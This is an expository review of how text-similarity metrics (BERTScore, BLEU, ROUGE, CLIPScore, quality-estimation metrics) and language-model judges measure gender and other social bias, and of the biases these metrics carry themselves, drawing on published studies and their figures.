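BERTScore has more trouble with small changes in wording than with ordinary paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs of questions, some with the same meaning and some without. In one set, the differences came from swapping words, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with different meanings, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.761 on ordinary questions and 0.685 on the swapped ones, while BLEU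 fell from 0.707 to 0.527. BERTScore handles word order better than BLEU, but it still got nearly a third of the swapped comparisons wrong.

BERTScore probably has difficulty with negation too, because it averages over all the words. Adding "not" to "the woman is qualified to lead the team" reverses the meaning, but if the eight shared words have a similarity of 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.60, F1 is still 0.95. These figures are also invented, and a real model might react more strongly, since adding "not" changes the embeddings of the words around it.

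BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. Among 1,000 reference texts, a word that occurs in 10 of them gets a weight of 4.6, and a word that occurs in 500 gets 0.69. In the weather example, this would give "cold" more influence and "not" less, since "not" is common in most collections.

### High scores for unrelated text

A raw BERTScore can be high even when two texts have little to do with each other. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, then compared the answers with people's replies. As a baseline, they compared the replies with answers to a different question.

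| | Range across the five models | Answers to a different question |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, raw | 0.853 to 0.866 | 0.843 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 0.198 to 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 0.286 to 0.292 | 0.047 |

A score of 0.85 doesn't mean that two texts are 85% alike. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read. It subtracts b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divides the result by 1 − b, so that unrelated sentences score about 0. This spreads the scores out but leaves their order unchanged.

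The five models' raw F1 scores are almost identical. BERTScore's precision seemed to separate the models better than any other measure, but most of that separation disappeared when Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for answer length. The models' average answers ranged from 12 to 33 words, and models with shorter answers scored higher. The adjustment reduced the largest gap between two models from 0.63 to 0.09 on Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. Cosine similarity gave gaps below 0.1 even without the adjustment, although it was the best measure for telling real answers from mismatched ones.

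The five models may be about equally good. Three language-model judges also gave them scores that differed only slightly, apart from a preference for longer answers on one of two criteria, and the study had no human ratings for comparison. So the study doesn't show that BERTScore missed a real difference in quality.

BERTScore could mislead researchers measuring bias in two ways. If a researcher considered answers about men and women equal whenever their raw score was above 0.8, most unrelated answers would probably pass. And if a model wrote shorter answers about one group, the difference in length could change the score even if the content was equally fair.

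### Comparing answers to a counterfactual pair

One way to test for bias is to give a model a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and measure how similar the answers are. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that does this for a company's own prompts. The package finds words that refer to gender or race, replaces them with words for another group, and compares the model's answers to the two versions.

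BERTScore could make this comparison by treating one answer as the reference, but LangFair uses BLEU, ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L then divides the sequence's length by the length of each answer and combines the two results as F1 does.

Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, gives the example of two answers, "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". Five of the seven words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.71, even though the answers differ only in their pronouns. Bouchard therefore recommends masking the gendered words first, which raises the score to 1. Comparing answers this way still requires a word list, both to mask words in the answers and to swap words in the prompts.

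BERTScore has also been used at an earlier stage of fairness testing, to filter generated test texts. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), a language model rewrote texts to remove references to a group. The researchers kept rewrites that scored above 0.5 on both BLEU and BERTScore, then had people judge whether these were good counterfactuals.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a "fairness bug" whenever the difference between two answers exceeds a threshold. It measures that difference using the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings or one of two older measures based on word statistics. This treats different answers as unfair and similar answers as fair, but neither assumption always holds, as these invented examples show.

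| Prompts | Answers | Similarity | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Tom / Anna become a nurse? | Both: "Nursing suits women because they are naturally caring." | Identical | No |
| Is he / she ready for promotion? (same work record) | "He is ready to lead the team." / "She is not ready to lead the team." | High | No |
| Which cancer screening should a man / woman ask about? | Prostate / breast and cervical | Lower | Yes |
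| Write a story about a boy / girl. | A boy builds a raft / a girl finds an old map | Low | Probably |

Bouchard accounts for the third case by having LangFair's users decide whether answers should be the same for every group. Career advice should be the same, but medical advice may need to differ by sex, so Bouchard leaves out the similarity scores for medical advice.

The story example makes Bouchard's own results harder to interpret. Five models from OpenAI and Google had cosine similarities between 0.891 and 0.911 when they summarised dialogues, but only 0.510 to 0.568 when they continued openings such as "The man should work as a". Bouchard takes the low scores as a sign that the models treat the groups differently. That may be partly true, but the scores could also be lower because an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways, while a summary has to stick to its source. Even two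 answers to the same prompt could be quite different, and the paper does not report how similar they were.

That comparison would be easy to add, because each model answered each of these prompts hundreds of times. If two answers about a man typically differ as much as an answer about a man and one about a woman, the gender in the prompt probably had little effect. If two answers about a man are typically much more alike than that, the difference needs explaining, though it might not be unfair.

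A similarity score also does not show whether one group got a worse answer. LangFair compares sentiment too, which can help. On a set of prompts about gender stereotypes, the cosine similarity between answers to male and female prompts was almost the same for GPT-4o (0.650) and GPT-4o-mini (0.647), but the gap in sentiment was 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.137 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models gave more positive answers to the male prompts.

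### Placing search results on a gender scale

Embeddings can also measure how strongly a single text leans towards one gender, as BOLD does with its gender direction. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* uses a similar direction to test whether search engines answer stereotypically female queries with stereotypically female language, and likewise for male queries. The measure, GSR, works in five steps.

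1. Take ten pairs of matching female and male words, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", or "Mary" and "John". Subtract one vector from the other in each pair, then find the single direction that best captures the ten differences.
2. Score each word by the cosine between its vector and this direction. With Word2Vec, which has one fixed vector per word, "sister" scores 0.31 and "brother" scores −0.22.
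3. Average the scores of the words in each query and each document, leaving out common words such as "the". Leave out the query's words when scoring a document, so that repeating them does not count as agreement.
4. Average the documents in each ranked list, using the same position discount as NFaiRR.
5. Plot each query's score against its list's score and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the GSR.

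If $q_i$ is the score of query i, $l_i$ is the score of its ranked list, and $\bar q$ and $\bar l$ are the averages over all queries, then

$$\text{GSR}=\frac{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(l_i-\bar l)}{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}$$

A GSR of 0.1 means that when one query scores 0.2 higher than another, its results score 0.02 higher on average. GSR is 0 if the results lean equally female for every query, because it measures how much the results' scores change with the query's score, not how male or female the results are overall.

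GSR can detect stereotypes in text that has no gendered terms. The researchers built documents such as "The plumber is hardworking" by combining jobs with adjectives that people associate with men or women. An artificial search engine that returned only stereotypical combinations had a GSR of 0.16. One that returned all combinations scored 0, and one that returned only the opposite combinations scored −0.16. A count of gendered terms would find nothing in any of these documents. A researcher could add "hardworking" to a word list, but an embedding scores almost any word without anyone having to list it.

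### How well GSR holds up

The researchers first checked that the gender direction matches stereotypes known from psychology. Career words leaned more male than family words, science words more than arts words, and assertiveness words more than warmth words. Male-dominated jobs also leaned more male than female-dominated ones. All four differences were statistically significant, with the weakest result for assertiveness and warmth (p = 0.022).

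They then tested search methods on Robust04, a collection of about 528,000 news documents and 249 queries, with human judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. They calculated GSR with Word2Vec and again with FastText, another set of word embeddings.

| Search method | GSR with Word2Vec | GSR with FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal engine that returns only relevant documents | 0.085 | 0.093 |
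| BM25 | 0.094 | 0.10 |
| MatchPyramid, a neural ranker | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| DRMM, a neural ranker | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Matching by average Word2Vec vectors | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Matching by average FastText vectors | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Even the ideal engine has a positive GSR, because relevant documents share vocabulary with the query. A useful article about in vitro fertilisation will probably contain words such as "mother" and "egg". The researchers therefore count only the amount above the ideal engine's score as reinforcing stereotypes. This makes sense, but it requires human relevance judgements and does not count bias already in the collection. If every relevant article about nursing relies on stereotypes, the ideal engine will return those articles and its score will still be used as the baseline.

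Rankers that match texts by their average word vectors had the highest GSR scores. Some of this may come from using the same embeddings to rank and to measure. The FastText ranker's GSR was 46% above the baseline when measured with Word2Vec, but 58% above it when measured with FastText. Still, all these rankers were well above the baseline with both sets of embeddings, so the overlap cannot explain the whole result.

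The two versions of GSR rank the search methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The comparison is not fully independent, because both versions use the same ten word pairs and many of the methods are variants of each other. For individual queries, the correlation between the two sets of gender scores was 0.78.

Some of the gender scores are wrong. "Child labor" was among the ten queries scored most female, apparently because "labor" also refers to childbirth and Word2Vec has only one vector for both meanings. The researchers acknowledge that averaging word scores also ignores negation, so a document that rejects a stereotype can score the same as one that repeats it.

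A single direction also doesn't capture everything that embeddings encode about gender. When the researchers removed the gender direction from one ranker's Word2Vec vectors, the ranker's GSR fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. Other parts of the vectors still carried information about gender, which suggests that GSR could miss some of it too.

More importantly, nobody asked search users whether results with a high GSR seemed stereotyped or affected their beliefs. The tests show that GSR responds to patterns that look like stereotypes, but not that people would notice them or consider them unfair.

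The gender direction is itself built from a word list. Just ten pairs of words determine the score of every other word. The pairs represent gender as binary and include two English first names. Other pairs could produce a different direction, so Antoniak and Mimno's advice to publish the words and test alternatives also applies here.

### Templates, seed words and choice of embedding

Newer models such as BERT give a word a different embedding in each sentence, so a researcher who wants to know whether BERT associates "she" with nursing has to choose a sentence to put the word in, usually a short template such as "She is a nurse". The researcher also has to choose which embedding to use, for example the one for the word or one for the whole sentence.

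Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared bias measures for pretrained language models and found that many were incompatible. The results depended heavily on the templates, the seed words and the choice of embedding. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing fairness in the task the model will perform.

Their advice concerns measures of bias inside a model's embeddings. It does not rule out BERTScore and GSR, which use embeddings to score texts, but these involve similar choices. BERTScore requires choosing a language model and one of its layers. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 models and chose the layer for each by comparing the scores with human ratings of translations. A model and layer that work well for translation might not be the best for detecting differences in how a text treats men and women, and the model may have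 learned stereotypes that affect the scores.

### Entailment and probability

Entailment models may handle negation better. They learn from labelled examples to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, so they should be able to distinguish "she is ready" from "she is not ready". *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared an entailment test with a more common test based on word probabilities. Both tests covered the same anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes, taken from a survey of the community.

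The probability test compares two sentences that apply a stereotype to different groups and records which one the language model assigns a higher probability. A score of 50% is ideal, and a higher score means the model favours the stereotype. For the entailment test, the researchers trained each model to predict whether a premise entails a conclusion, then gave it a premise such as "James is queer" and the conclusion "James is a danger to children". The unbiased answer is that the premise neither supports nor contradicts the conclusion. In the simplest version, the score is the share of cases in which a premise such as "James is queer" makes the conclusion more likely than "James is heterosexual" does.

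The two tests often disagreed. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the entailment results into a percentage and compared them with the probability scores for six models, each with and without extra training to reduce bias. The highest R² was 0.328, so the probability score explained at most a third of the variation in any entailment score.

The disagreement can change whether an attempt to reduce bias appears to have worked. Extra training on news articles lowered one BERT model's probability score from 70.7% to 58.5%, an apparent improvement, but raised its entailment score from 63.2% to 79.5%.

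The eight entailment scores did not agree well with each other either. Only five of the 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5, and two of those five paired scores with very similar formulas. Some of the variation may be random, because the researchers trained each model to judge entailment only once, and retraining could change the scores. The models are also old and small by current standards. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither test is better in all cases and recommend using both, along with tests of the finished application.

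## Social bias inside BERTScore and similar metrics

The language models behind BERTScore learn stereotypes from the text they train on, so BERTScore could score a sentence that fits a stereotype higher than an equally good one that doesn't. This matters because developers use such scores to choose between systems, and sometimes to train them. In *BERTScore is Unfair*, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested five metrics that use language models, including BERTScore, and five older ones that match words or characters.

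### The carpenter and the clerk

Each test compares two candidate texts with the same reference. One reference begins "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk" and ends "because the clerk needed a desk". The candidates replace the second "the clerk" with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't give the clerk's gender, so Sun and colleagues argue that a fair metric would score both equally. On a scale from 0 to 100, BERTScore gave 70.14 to "she" and 38.87 to "he". The other four model-based metrics also scored "she" higher, in line with the stereotype that clerks are women. When the pronoun referred to a chief who tipped a housekeeper, all five metrics scored "he" higher.

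The researchers built 396 such pairs for gender from WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether programs link pronouns to the right person. For the other five attributes they used CrowS-Pairs, a crowdsourced collection of stereotyped sentences, which gave 179 pairs for race, 130 for socioeconomic status, 105 for religion, 71 for age and 62 for physical appearance. They wrote neutral references by removing the identity word or replacing it with a vaguer one, for example by changing "old people" to "people".

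They then rescaled each metric's scores and averaged the gaps between candidates. If $S$ is a raw score, and $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the metric's lowest and highest scores on the dataset, then

$$\hat S=100\times\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}\qquad\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat S_{i,1}-\hat S_{i,2}\right|$$

where N is the number of pairs. The carpenter pair adds a gap of 31.27 to BERTScore's total. A metric that always gave both candidates the same score would have a bias of 0.

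| Metric | Gender | Race | Age | Average of all six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.19 | 2.35 | 1.16 |
| NIST (a variant of BLEU) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 0.93 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 3.83 | 1.76 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 1.08 | 2.79 | 6.03 | 3.81 |
| chrF (matches characters) | 1.23 | 1.89 | 3.43 | 2.17 |
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 2.59 | 8.23 | 6.30 |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.97 | 6.69 | 5.82 |
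| BARTScore | 9.47 | 1.67 | 3.83 | 4.92 |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 3.35 | 7.24 | 7.84 |
| BLEURT | 20.93 | 4.21 | 16.52 | 13.42 |

For gender, the average gap was 7 to 21 points for the model-based metrics and below 1.3 for the older ones. The contrast is much weaker for other types of bias. METEOR, which uses no language model, had a larger gap for race than BERTScore, PRISM or BARTScore. Sun and colleagues attribute the older metrics' larger gaps for age and socioeconomic status to the greater changes in wording those pairs required. These changes probably account for part of the model-based metrics' gaps there too, so the gender results are the strongest evidence of learned stereotypes.

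### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

The bias could come from the language model itself, which the paper calls intrinsic bias, or enter when researchers turn the model into a metric, which it calls extrinsic bias. The five metrics use language models in three ways:

- BERTScore and MoverScore match the embeddings of words in the two texts.
- BLEURT uses regression: its developers trained a model to predict human ratings.
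- PRISM and BARTScore use generation: they measure how probable a model finds one text given the other.

In one example, MoverScore matched "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the", which shows how a stereotype inside a model can change a score.

Sun and colleagues swapped different language models into the metrics and concluded that the type of metric affects bias more than the model does. Averaged over the six attributes, BLEURT's bias ranged from 9.8 to 15.2, compared with 5.1 to 7.8 for the matching metrics and 4.9 to 5.8 for the generation metrics. Sun and colleagues suspect that BLEURT picked up extra bias from the human ratings, but they did not test this.

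For gender alone, however, the choice of model makes a large difference. BERTScore's gap was 3.75 with RoBERTa-base and 8.73 with BERT-base, a model of similar size. BLEURT's was 6.47 with the smallest model and 29.97 with BERT-base. BARTScore's gap also depends on the direction of the calculation. It was 14.17 for the probability of the candidate given the reference, but 3.69 for the probability of the reference given the candidate. A bias figure for BERTScore or BARTScore therefore applies only to the version tested.

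### Why BLEU and ROUGE give equal scores

BLEU and ROUGE give "she" and "he" the same score in the table because neither word is in the reference. Of the 14 words in the carpenter reference, 12 have a match in each candidate, so ROUGE-1 recall is 0.86 for both. It would also be 0.86 for "because Tuesday needed a desk", since these metrics treat all unmatched words alike. The equal scores therefore don't show that BLEU and ROUGE are fairer or that they can detect bias.

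If the reference did contain a pronoun, repeating it would raise a system's n-gram scores, whether or not it reflected a stereotype. Suppose a human translator wrote "she" for a nurse whose gender the original did not specify. A system that also wrote "she" would get a higher ROUGE score than one that wrote "he". Sun and colleagues rule this out by using neutral references, but real references are not always neutral.

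*Gender in Danger?* (2020) uses this sensitivity to measure how well a translation system handles gender, which a single BLEU score cannot show. For each correct reference translation, it adds a wrong one that differs only in the gender of the marked words, then compares the system's BLEU scores against the two versions.

The test also gives little evidence of whether a metric could measure bias in a text, since it measures bias inside the metric. A metric that lowered the score of every stereotyped candidate would do badly, because the formula counts any gap as bias. That is reasonable for a quality metric, which should not change its score because of someone's gender, but a researcher looking for a bias detector would need a different test.

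### Rescaling and absolute differences

Rescaling each metric's scores to fill the range from 0 to 100 makes gaps hard to compare between metrics. If raw BERTScores on the gender pairs ran from 0.94 to 0.99, for example, the carpenter gap of 31 points would be a raw difference of only 0.016. A single unusually low score would widen the range and shrink every other gap. BLEURT's figure of 21 therefore does not show that it is three times as biased as BERTScore. But rescaling cannot make equal scores unequal, so the contrast with BLEU and ROUGE on gender is real. It would be more practical to measure how often changing a pronoun reverses the order of a good translation and a worse one.

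The formula also does not record which candidate scored higher. Sun and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix. They argue that if a metric scored the stereotypical candidate higher in half of the pairs and lower in the other half, signed differences could average to 0 even though the metric gave the two candidates unequal scores in every pair. This is a good reason to report absolute differences, but absolute differences cannot show whether the gaps follow stereotypes.

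The appendix therefore gives signed averages for gender as well. If a positive average means a lean towards the stereotype, we can use the signed and absolute averages to estimate the share of the total gap that favours it. For BERTScore, this share is (6.99 + 4.43) / (2 × 6.99), or 82%.

| Metric | Absolute average | Signed average | Share of the total gap that favours the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
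| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 | 82% |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 3.54 | 69% |
| BLEURT (with BERT-large) | 27.08 | 7.92 | 65% |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.31 | 59% |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 | 56% |

BERTScore's gaps mostly follow the stereotype, while MoverScore's are almost as likely to go against it as to follow it. This may be because MoverScore tends to score one pronoun higher whatever the job, which would match the stereotype for some jobs and contradict it for others.

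Another experiment from the same year supports this explanation. In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) took image captions about men and made a second version of each that described a woman instead. The reference captions mentioned no gender. BLEU always gave both versions the same score. MoverScore scored the male version higher for 67% of captions in one collection and 83% in another, and BLEURT did so for at least 90% in both.

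BERTScore's average scores for male and female captions were identical to three decimal places. It scored the male version higher for 59% of captions in a set of 340 and 56% in a set of 203, though the 56% result could be due to chance. BERTScore's gender bias therefore seems small for ordinary captions and larger for sentences written to bring out stereotypes about jobs.

Placing words in sentences also reduced the measured racial bias. When Gao and Wan compared single words, BERTScore associated European American names with pleasant words much more strongly than it did African American names, with differences of about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations. In short sentences such as "This is [name]", the differences fell below 0.2 standard deviations and were no longer significant.

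### Bias in scoring image captions

Image captioning has a clearer right answer, because a caption can misstate the pictured person's gender. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, studied CLIPScore, which compares the embeddings of a caption and a picture without a reference caption. They collected 92,049 pictures of people and wrote two captions for each, one with the correct gender and one with the wrong gender.

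For about 55% of the jobs, activities and objects in the pictures, CLIPScore picked the right caption significantly more often for one gender than for the other. It was more accurate for women among make-up artists, for instance, and for men among miners. The n-gram metrics always picked the right caption, and so scored 0 for bias, because the reference stated the person's gender and the right caption therefore matched it better. On the carpenter pairs, they scored close to 0 because they did not distinguish between the candidates.

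Qiu and colleagues also tested what happens when a captioning model learns from a biased metric. Training with CLIPScore as the reward raised the share of captions with the wrong gender from 6.3% to 6.8% on their pictures, a small but statistically significant increase. On COCO, a standard dataset, the share rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, which was not significant. Training with CIDEr, an n-gram metric for captions, lowered the COCO share from 1.4% to 1.2%.

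To address this, they added the two scores together. The combined score showed no gender bias on their pictures, and its correlation with human ratings of captions was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for CLIPScore and 0.44 for CIDEr. But CIDEr can correct CLIPScore only when the reference states the gender. If the reference said "a person at a desk", CIDEr would usually give the male and female captions the same score, and any difference between their combined scores would come from CLIPScore.

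A metric can also be too insensitive to reveal bias in the captions it scores. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) gave six models different sets of example captions before asking them for new ones. The models' gender bias shifted substantially between sets, but CLIPScore, which averaged between 25 and 35, never varied by more than 0.67 points. BLEU varied more for some models, but its changes did not match the changes in bias. Good scores on either metric would therefore be poor evidence that a captioning system treats men and women equally.

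### Lower scores for feminine and gender-neutral translations

Translators often have to choose a gender that the English text leaves open. "Academic" could refer to a man or a woman, but Italian has separate masculine and feminine forms. Quality-estimation metrics score a translation against the original text rather than a reference translation, so they have no human choice of gender to match.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of these metrics on professional translations from English into eight languages. When the English did not reveal someone's gender, most metrics gave masculine translations higher scores than feminine ones that differed only in the gendered words. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, even though a neutral translation does not require guessing the person's gender.

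Small differences in scores can have large effects when developers use a cut-off to select training data. For example, keeping only English–Italian translations with a CometKiwi 23 XXL score of at least 0.8 would retain 75% of the masculine versions but only 63% of the feminine ones. A translation system would then be trained on fewer feminine forms, even though the discarded translations were just as good.

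Equal scores could still mean that a metric ignores gender, as BLEU does. Zaranis and colleagues therefore added sentences in which a word such as "her" makes the right form clear. A good metric should score both forms equally when the gender is unknown and score the right one higher when it is known. The language model Mistral 7B, prompted to rate translations, scored both forms almost equally when the gender was unknown, but failed to pick the right form in 74% of cases when it was known. CometKiwi 23 XXL failed in 7% of these cases, and slightly less often for women than for men. Another metric, xCOMET XL, failed in 10%, but 1.8 times as often for women as for men.

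Tests of newer metrics showed the same pattern. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five in *FairQE*, including two versions of MetricX-24 and a prompted GPT-4.1-mini. On average, all five gave lower scores to feminine translations than to masculine ones in all six languages tested. Most differences were 3% or less, but the difference for CometKiwi 23 XL in French was nearly 10%. All five also scored neutral translations 1% to 6% below gendered ones in German, Spanish and Italian.

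The evidence on neutral wording is harder to interpret because making a sentence neutral can require rephrasing more than one word, and a metric might lower its score because the new phrasing is unusual or less fluent. There are also many ways to make a sentence neutral. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), three professional translators per language each rewrote the same 200 sentences, partly to see how much their solutions would differ. This variety is a problem for metrics that compare a translation with a single reference. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023) questioned whether existing metrics were suitable for neutral translation.

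Poor test data can exaggerate the bias against feminine forms. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined the Icelandic part of GAMBIT+, a 2025 test set whose creators also reported that metrics favour masculine forms. A language model had written the translations, and many of the feminine job titles were wrong or did not exist. Icelandic generally uses masculine job titles for everyone, and an earlier study had found only eight feminine nouns among 394. A metric should give an invented word a lower score. This objection applies much less to the results of Zaranis and colleagues, because professional translators wrote their test sentences.

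### What debiasing adapters achieve and cost

Sun and colleagues tried to correct the metrics with debiasing adapters, small trainable layers added to the language model while the rest of it stayed unchanged. They trained the adapters on about 800,000 examples. Half were pairs such as "he" and "she" with a neutral reference, used to train the metric to score both the same. The other half trained the metric to keep its original scores for ordinary sentences.

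| Metric and language model | Gender gap | Correlation with human ratings of translations | Correlation with human ratings of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-large | 4.39 → 2.69 | 0.796 → 0.792 | 0.464 → 0.468 |
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 8.73 → 4.21 | 0.796 → 0.794 | 0.465 → 0.473 |
| BLEURT, BERT-base | 29.97 → 10.46 | 0.766 → 0.807 | not reported |
| BARTScore, BART-base | 3.67 → 2.35 | 0.775 → 0.767 | 0.325 → 0.307 |

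The adapters reduced the gender gap by 36% to 65%. BARTScore's correlation with ratings of summaries fell by about 5.5%, the largest drop, while BLEURT's correlation with ratings of translations improved. The researchers trained adapters only for gender, so the results may not carry over to race or religion. The training pairs also closely resembled the test pairs, which probably made the test easier.

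More seriously, they didn't check whether the corrected metrics still penalize a wrong gender when the reference states the right one. An adapter that made BERTScore ignore the difference between "he" and "she" would reduce the measured bias, because the metric would score both the same, as BLEU does on the carpenter pairs. The ordinary sentences in the training data may prevent this, but only a test like that of Zaranis and colleagues could show whether they do.

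Another option is to replace the language model with one whose gender bias has already been reduced. With a version of BERT-large trained on text with gendered words swapped, BERTScore's gap fell from 4.39 to 2.09, and its correlation with ratings of translations barely changed (0.796 to 0.794). This worked better than the adapter, but such models exist for few of the metrics and only for some kinds of bias.

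Jang and colleagues keep the original metric and adjust its scores. Their system, FairQE, uses a language model to write masculine, feminine and neutral versions of a translation, then scores them all with the original metric. If the source leaves the gender open and the highest and lowest scores differ by $b$, the final score combines the metric's score with a separate rating from the language model, which has a weight of

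$$w=\frac{5b}{1+5b}$$

If the feminine version scores 0.80 and the masculine one 0.85, $b$ is 0.05 and $w$ is 0.2. Even if the language model rates both versions equally, the gap only shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04. FairQE brought feminine and masculine scores closer in all six languages, but neutral translations still scored lower than gendered ones. The language model that supplies its ratings, GPT-4.1-mini, favoured masculine translations when used as a metric on its own.

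### Surface overlap or corrected semantic metrics

BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr remain a sensible choice when good references state the right gender, as in the captioning experiment, because they add no learned stereotypes and anyone can trace their scores. But they still undervalue paraphrases and reproduce any stereotypes in the references.

The alternative is to use semantic metrics and correct them. This seems the better choice for judging text quality, because their scores usually match human judgements more closely and the corrections reduce accuracy only slightly. Developers would need to test the exact version they use, on pairs where the gender is known and pairs where it is unknown. Some metrics may already be good enough without correction. CometKiwi 23 XXL, for example, handled known genders well, but it would still need a fix or a different cut-off before anyone used it to filter training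 data.

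## Word counts and language-model judges tested against people

BERTScore and similar metrics need a reference or source text, which search results usually lack, so researchers who want to improve on word counts often use a language-model judge. They write a prompt that explains what counts as bias, add a passage, and have a language model label or rate it. A judge can use word order and context, so it should handle many of the cases that word lists get wrong. But its labels do not always match people's, and how well they match has depended heavily on the prompt and on what the researchers asked people.

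### How people labelled 893 passages

The most detailed comparison for search results uses 893 passages that crowdworkers labelled for Mousavian and colleagues. The passages are the top ten results from each of four rankers, BM25 and three neural ones, for 40 randomly chosen queries. Half of the queries came from the larger MS MARCO query set and half from the 215 sensitive queries.

About 180 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia labelled the passages. Three people labelled each passage, and an expert chose the label when all three disagreed. The resulting dataset, MSMGenderBias, has 144 male and 113 female passages, and the rest are neutral.

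Under the guidelines, crowdworkers judged whether a passage was "explicitly" about one gender, not whether it was unfair, so the labels mostly record whom a passage is about. The crowdworkers were told to look for gendered terms and uneven coverage, and to treat words such as "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry" as neutral. A passage telling nurses to wear lipstick would therefore count as neutral. One of the examples labelled "Male" was a plain description of Elon Musk as an entrepreneur, which few people would call biased.

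The researchers also hid test questions among the passages and rejected anyone who got more than 20% of them wrong. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove people who had a different idea of bias.

### Sixteen judge settings against one word count

The judges' prompt was similar to the crowdworkers' guidelines and listed three things to consider: how often gendered terms occur, whether the information is balanced, and whether the opening represents all genders equally. The researchers tried the prompt with no examples, with one neutral example, and with three examples, one for each label. They also asked GPT-4o to explain its reasoning, but the open models often failed to follow the required format when asked for an explanation.

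The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels. The word count uses no prompt, so its score is the same in every MSMGenderBias column.

| | MSMGenderBias, no examples | One example | Three examples | With reasoning | Best result on Grep-BiasIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 | – | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.27 | – | 0.76 |
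| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | – | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not trained on instructions | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 | – | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The paper's abstract gives the best judges' advantage over the word count as 58.77% on Grep-BiasIR and 18.51% on MSMGenderBias. These figures are differences in kappa (0.86 − 0.27 and 0.57 − 0.39) multiplied by 100. Relative to the word count's kappa, the improvements are 217% and 48%.

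On MSMGenderBias, only four of the 16 judge settings beat the word count. GPT-4o did worse than the word count with two of its four prompts, so a researcher who wrote a sensible prompt without checking it against human judgements could easily have ended up with a less accurate measure.

The best result is also somewhat inflated, because Mousavian and colleagues chose the setting using the same passages they scored it on. If we treat the passages as independent, the margin of error is about 0.06 for Llama's 0.57 and 0.08 for the word count's 0.39. Llama's lead over the word count is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's 0.46 is too close to the word count's result to rule out chance.

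The judges also had a harder task, because they had to name the gender as well, while the word count was only used to separate neutral passages from the rest. Llama still reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for the word count and 71% for calling every passage neutral. A fairer test would also use the word count to assign a gender, choosing whichever has more terms.

A single neutral example raised Llama's kappa from 0.22 to 0.57, but adding a male and a female example lowered it to 0.28. One untested explanation is that the neutral example made Llama more willing to answer "neutral", which is correct for most of these passages.

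The annotators' agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.575) implies that two of them would give the same label to about 81% of passages. Llama therefore agreed with the majority about as often as one annotator agreed with another.

The guidelines make the word count's 0.39 more surprising, because BOLD's crowdworkers also judged which gender a text conveyed, and a plain count scored about 0.77 there. Asking about bias instead of gender therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, although the samples differ in other ways. A likelier reason is that the neutrality score treats a passage with a single gendered term as neutral, while a person may label it male because of one "he". People also recognise names, as in the Elon Musk example, which contains no gendered term.

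### A dataset made by swapping gendered words

Subtle bias explains little of the word count's even lower kappa on *Grep-BiasIR*, because the dataset's creators made the male, female and neutral versions of its documents by swapping the gendered words. They took most of the documents from Google's results. For the query "how to become ceo", the male version of one document is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?", and the other versions replace "men" with "women" or "people".

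The creators list only eight male words and eight female words used for these swaps. A program that searched for those 16 words should label almost every document correctly. Yet the word count was right only 57% of the time, while calling every document gendered would have been right 67% of the time.

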